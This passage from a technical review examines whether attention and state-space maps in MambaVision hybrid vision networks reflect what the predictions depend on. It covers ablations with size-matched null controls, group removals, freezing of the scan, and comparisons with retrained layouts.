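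Only the perturbation tests included a central blob as a baseline. On ImageNet, the score was the area under the curve for removing the darkest pixels first minus the area for removing the brightest first, so higher is better. The blob scored 1.26, RFEM 8.05 and AttnLRP 8.69, which is good evidence that RFEM's map contains much more than a preference for the centre. The blob would have been at least as useful in the gaze tests.

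Filtering takes 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.011 for rollout. For a Vision Transformer, it seems a worthwhile improvement on rollout when only the attention weights are available. It doesn't help with MambaVision, where the same obstacles apply as for rollout.

### When people use maps to check a model

Giving people a task tests more directly whether a map helps them. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a network would correctly answer questions about pictures. Some saw attention maps and error maps, which mark regions that might lead the network to a wrong answer. Their predictions were 30% more accurate than those made with baseline attention maps or no explanation.

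The study supports showing people where a model may go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about attention maps themselves. The improvement came from combining improved attention maps with error maps, so the error maps may account for most of it. The figure also refers to "helpful" maps, so the average benefit may be smaller.

When people predict whether a network is right, their baseline score depends on the network's accuracy. If it is right on 80% of the images, people who always guess "right" will be correct 80% of the time without looking at any map. A map should therefore be judged by whether it helps them identify the other 20%. A map that always highlights the object could make this harder, because it looks equally reassuring whether the network is right or wrong. The oesophagus network's maps might have had this effect on a doctor.

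Akula and Zhu's study measured trust and reliance instead. None of these user studies tested a hybrid vision network. A useful experiment would be to show one group MambaVision's attention maps and another group maps from different images, then compare how often each group caught the network's mistakes. If both groups did equally well, MambaVision's maps would not be helping people spot mistakes, even if the maps closely matched the objects.

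## Experiments that remove whole blocks from hybrid networks

A heatmap from one attention block explains little about a prediction if the network would make the same prediction without that block. Researchers test this by disabling blocks in a trained network and measuring how much accuracy falls.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) deleted single blocks from plain Vision Transformers, so that the tokens passed along the skip connection unchanged. Deleting almost any one block after the first reduced accuracy only a little, and deleting several reduced it gradually. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and SwinV2 sometimes became slightly more accurate on average after losing a moderate number of layers.

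Bhojanapalli and colleagues also removed all attention between patches in some blocks, leaving only attention between patches and the class token. This hurt performance a lot in the first blocks but very little in the last ones. A heatmap of one patch's attention in a late block of such a network therefore shows an exchange of information that could be removed with little effect on the prediction. The result may not apply to MambaVision, which has no class token.

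### Mean ablation and the size-matched null

Deleting a block can lower accuracy either because later layers lack the information it supplied or because any disturbance at that point would disrupt them. Kousar and Zia separated these explanations in MambaVision, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

They used mean ablation, which replaces a mixer's output with an average. For each channel, they averaged the output over all tokens of 256 reference images. Later layers then receive a typical output that is the same for every image and every location. The skip connection and the block's MLP keep working. If $x$ is the mixer's output for a token and $\bar x$ the average, the replacement adds

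$$\Delta=\bar x-x$$

to the residual stream. The size-matched null adds the same numbers with the channels shuffled. This disturbance has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

Suppose a mixer's output is (4, 1, 0) and its average output is (1, 1, 4). Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, which is the same as adding (−3, 0, 4), a vector of length 5. One shuffle of that vector is (0, −3, 4), which has the same length but changes the output to (4, −2, 4). If later layers score the class by subtracting the third channel from the first, the score falls from 4 to −3 under mean ablation and from 4 to 0 under the shuffled change.

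| Version | Output | Class score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | – |
| Mean ablation | (1, 1, 4) | −3 | 7 |
| Size-matched null | (4, −2, 4) | 0 | 4 |

The difference of 3 is the content effect, the extra damage from losing this particular output. If both drops had been 7, the ablation would have shown only that the network is sensitive to a disturbance of that size at that point.

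The result depends on the shuffle, since adding (4, −3, 0) instead would raise the score to 8. Kousar and Zia therefore averaged ten shuffles per block, applying each one identically to all images and tokens. They also used another null that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels, such as turning (−3, 0, 4) into (−3, 0, −4), which keeps large changes in the channels where they occurred.

### Removing one block at a time

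The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy MambaVision-T lost when the researchers disabled each of its six attention blocks. The intact network scored 82.19%.

| Attention block | Loss, mean ablation | Loss, null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage three, first | 1.13 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| Stage three, second | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Stage three, third | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Stage three, fourth | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
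| Stage four, first | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| Stage four, second | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |

Removing the first attention block of stage three caused the largest loss in the network, but the null caused at least as large a loss there. The result is therefore not evidence that the block computes something especially important, although an ordinary ablation study, which has no null, would suggest that it does. Removing each of the six state-space mixers caused a loss of 0.08 to 0.28 points, and their nulls caused losses of 0.11 to 0.28.

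Only the last attention block had a content effect that stayed significant after correcting for 12 tests. Its map is a natural choice for a figure, but disabling the block changed the number of correct answers by only 116 in 50,000.

Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The interval is well within the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia set before running the ten shuffles. But the average hides some differences because positive and negative effects cancel.

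The location of a disturbance mattered more than its content. Disturbing the stream by about 19% of its length at the second attention block of stage three reduced performance by 0.58 points. A disturbance of about the same relative size at that stage's second state-space mixer reduced it by 0.08 points.

To check that the test can detect content, the researchers applied it to two networks without state-space layers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. The content share in the last column compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage, after a correction for noise. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage from removing each block.

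| Network | Average loss per block | Most that real removal exceeded the null | Most that the null exceeded real removal | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

Removing the real content did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 more in Swin-T, so the test does detect content. The 8.75-point gap in the other direction comes from DeiT-Small's first layer, where the null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4. Shuffling can move a large change into a channel that normally has small values, which may do more harm than removing the block's output. In MambaVision, sign flips gave nearly the same results as shuffling, so this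 problem probably doesn't explain why the damage from the real ablation matched the damage from the null there.

MambaVision's content effects look small partly because all its losses are small. As a share of the damage, they are similar to those of Swin-T as a whole, though far below DeiT-Small's. The estimate for MambaVision-B is uninformative because sampling noise alone would give about 0.32. The safest conclusion is that MambaVision loses very little when any one block is disabled, though its blocks may still compute something specific.

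Whether a block appears to help can depend on the measure used. Disabling the last attention block lowered accuracy but raised the average log-probability of the correct class. The intact network is underconfident, averaging 61% confidence with 82% accuracy, and some interventions make it more confident even when it is wrong. Deletion AUC is also computed from class probabilities, so a deletion test on MambaVision should report accuracy as well.

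### Removing all blocks of one type

Disabling one block may do little harm because other blocks supply similar information. Kousar and Zia therefore disabled all of a network's state-space mixers at once and, in a separate experiment, all of its attention blocks.

A fair null for removing a group of blocks has to preserve how the blocks' disturbances add up. If two blocks each add (3, 0), the total has length 6. If the experimenter shuffles them separately, they may become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the total has length about 4.2. The aligned null in the table uses the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which keeps the total length unchanged. All losses are in percentage points.

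| Network and group | Sum of single losses | Loss when disabled together | Ratio | Loss under the aligned null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, state-space | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 |
| MambaVision-T, attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 |
| MambaVision-S, state-space | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.0 | 1.54 |
| MambaVision-S, attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.2 | 3.82 |
| MambaVision-B, state-space | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
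| MambaVision-B, attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.4 | 1.10 |

Disabling a whole group of blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the combined damage from disabling each block alone. The aligned nulls did far less damage, so the groups carry information that the single-block tests missed.

This compounding was much less specific to content when blocks were disabled in pairs. Disabling the first two attention blocks of stage three separately caused losses that add up to 1.7 points, but disabling them together caused a loss of about 3.9. Of the four strongest pairs, this was the only one that compounded significantly more than its aligned null.

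An attention block can therefore produce a striking map even if the prediction doesn't depend on that block alone. But the map may still be relevant when disabling the block causes only a small loss, because the other attention blocks may compensate. The group result is better evidence that MambaVision's attention matters to its predictions. Even so, MambaVision-T classified 61.6% of the images correctly when each of its six attention blocks gave the same average output for every image. The convolutions, scans and MLPs were enough to classify those images correctly, although the intact network may also have used attention.

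These experiments measure the effect of removing a whole block, so they don't show whether the bright cells in its attention map mattered more than the dark ones. Removing either of two blocks could reduce performance equally even if their maps were completely different. A map could also be irrelevant on most images but important on a few, which an average over 50,000 images would hide.

A study of language models shows why the type of control matters. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid with 24 layers. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers typically did less harm, with perplexity averaging only about 350 in four of five trials. The other trial removed the first layer and reached 204,370,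 which raised the overall average to 41,154 and made attention look unusually dispensable by comparison. A size-matched null avoids this problem because it disturbs the same positions as the real ablation.

### Freezing the scan

Mamba's scan selects what enters its running summary using three image-dependent values: the step size, $B$ and $C$. To measure how much MambaVision depends on this selection, Kousar and Zia replaced all three with their averages over the reference images at each token position. The frozen scan still processes the image, but it uses the same three values at a given position for every image.

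Freezing a single mixer lowered the score by at most 0.23 points, even when the researchers also averaged over positions. Freezing the image-dependent part in all six mixers of MambaVision-T lowered it by 0.79 points, or 20% of the 3.90-point drop from disabling the mixers. The share was 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B. Most of the effect came from $B$ and $C$, while the step size followed an almost fixed schedule over positions.

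A low share could also mean that freezing fails to remove selection. To check this, the researchers applied the same code to a small Mamba language model that had to repeat random sequences, which requires selection. Freezing $B$ or $C$ reduced its copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

The scan's matrix depends only on the frozen quantities, so fixing all of them would make its implicit attention map identical for every photograph. The state-space mixers would still keep 68% to 80% of their contribution to accuracy. Differences between the implicit maps of two images therefore reflect a process that accounts for only a fifth to a third of that contribution. Some of the rest comes from the channels that bypass the scan.

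Kousar and Zia also measured how far the maps reach, using 1,000 images. In the state-space mixers of stage three, the average distance was 1.7 to 2.8 cells horizontally but only 0.5 to 1.4 vertically, as would be expected from a row-by-row scan, which should produce horizontal streaks. In the attention blocks of stage three, the average distance was 83% to 101% of the value for evenly spread attention. In those of stage four, it was 114% to 119%. These figures support the prediction that MambaVision has few local heads, but the researchers averaged the heads before measuring, which could hide some local ones.

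Most of the weight in the implicit maps lies close to the query, but the faint weights farther away also affect accuracy. When the researchers limited the frozen scan to the current token and the 31 before it, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points more than with the full frozen scan. Many dim cells can thus matter together, which is easy to miss in a heatmap because the few brightest cells stand out. The effect may differ in the intact network, since the test used the frozen scan.

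### Limits and a protocol for further tests

The biggest limitation is that the state-space mixers always come before the attention blocks in each stage. Disabling attention may therefore cause a larger loss because of the blocks' position rather than their type. NVIDIA has also released only one trained network per size, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

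Real and null damage may not match as closely on other images either. On images with added Gaussian noise, disabling the first state-space mixer did 4.1 points more damage than its null, while disabling the first attention block did 4.0 points less damage than its null. The study covers only image classification and one family of hybrids.

Kousar and Zia recommend eight steps for such experiments:

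1. Compute the averages for mean ablation from the kind of images under test, and recompute them if the resolution changes.
2. Disable the block and compare the results with the intact network on the same images.
3. Repeat the test with several shuffles and another kind of null.
4. Plot the damage against the size of the disturbance to find sensitive positions.
5. Compare the pooled effect with a margin fixed in advance, and scale the effects by the damage.
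6. Report accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the correct class.
7. Disable groups and neighbouring pairs, using aligned nulls.
8. Freeze a mechanism such as selection in all blocks at once, and check the method on a task that needs it.

The first step can change the result. At 384 pixels, the content effect was 0.23 points with averages computed at that resolution, but about zero with the 224-pixel averages. The nulls need little compute, since one pass of MambaVision-T over the 50,000 prepared images takes about two minutes on a Tesla T4, an older graphics card. Steps three and seven are the most useful for someone who wants to publish a heatmap, because they show whether the block's own output matters and whether other blocks can replace it.

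### Why retraining gives different answers

When Hatamizadeh and Kautz compared positions for attention, they trained a separate version of MambaVision-T for each layout.

| Position of attention in stages three and four | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.3 |
| First half | 81.5 |
| Alternating, attention first | 81.4 |
| Alternating, state-space first | 81.6 |
| Last quarter | 81.9 |
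| Last half | 82.3 |

The last half beat the first half by 0.8 points. Each layout has only one reported figure and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be noise.

The whole range is only one point, whereas disabling all the attention blocks of the trained network caused a drop of more than 20. The two results are compatible because every layer adapts to the layout during training, so other components can learn to perform the function attention would otherwise have. When an experimenter disables blocks afterwards, the remaining layers are still adapted to receiving the disabled blocks' output. Retraining therefore shows which design can reach the highest accuracy. A heatmap describes one trained network, and removal shows what that network depends on, so removal is the more relevant test of whether the block behind the heatmap matters.

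The same difference appears for state-space layers. Kousar and Zia cite MambaOut, which removes the state-space scan from the Mamba block and, when trained from scratch, matched the original on ImageNet. A network may therefore not need a scan to classify images well, even though the trained MambaVision loses accuracy without its state-space mixers.

Attention maps and retraining experiments can still agree. *Less is More* (2021) describes training PVT-S, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, without attention in some of those stages. Leaving attention out of the first two stages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, while leaving it out of the last two caused a huge drop. In the first stage of the full network, the attention maps showed tokens attending almost only to themselves. Such attention moves little information between locations, which is consistent with the small loss in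 accuracy.

Removal experiments can give conflicting results about which attention blocks in a stage matter most. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) reports that removing attention from the end of a stage seriously harmed a Swin network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. That result helped motivate a hybrid with attention at the ends of stages, which outperformed purely convolutional networks. But when Kousar and Zia tested Swin-T on ImageNet, disabling the first attention block of a stage did more harm than disabling the last in three of the four stages. The studies used different datasets and may have disabled the blocks differently, so neither is enough on its own to support a rule about which block's map to examine.

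The alternative layouts that Hatamizadeh and Kautz trained would be ideal for separating the effect of a mixer's type from the effect of its position. In the version with attention first, if disabling attention still hurt performance much more than disabling the state-space mixers, type would be the likelier cause of the larger loss. If disabling the state-space mixers hurt performance more, the larger loss would come mainly from position.
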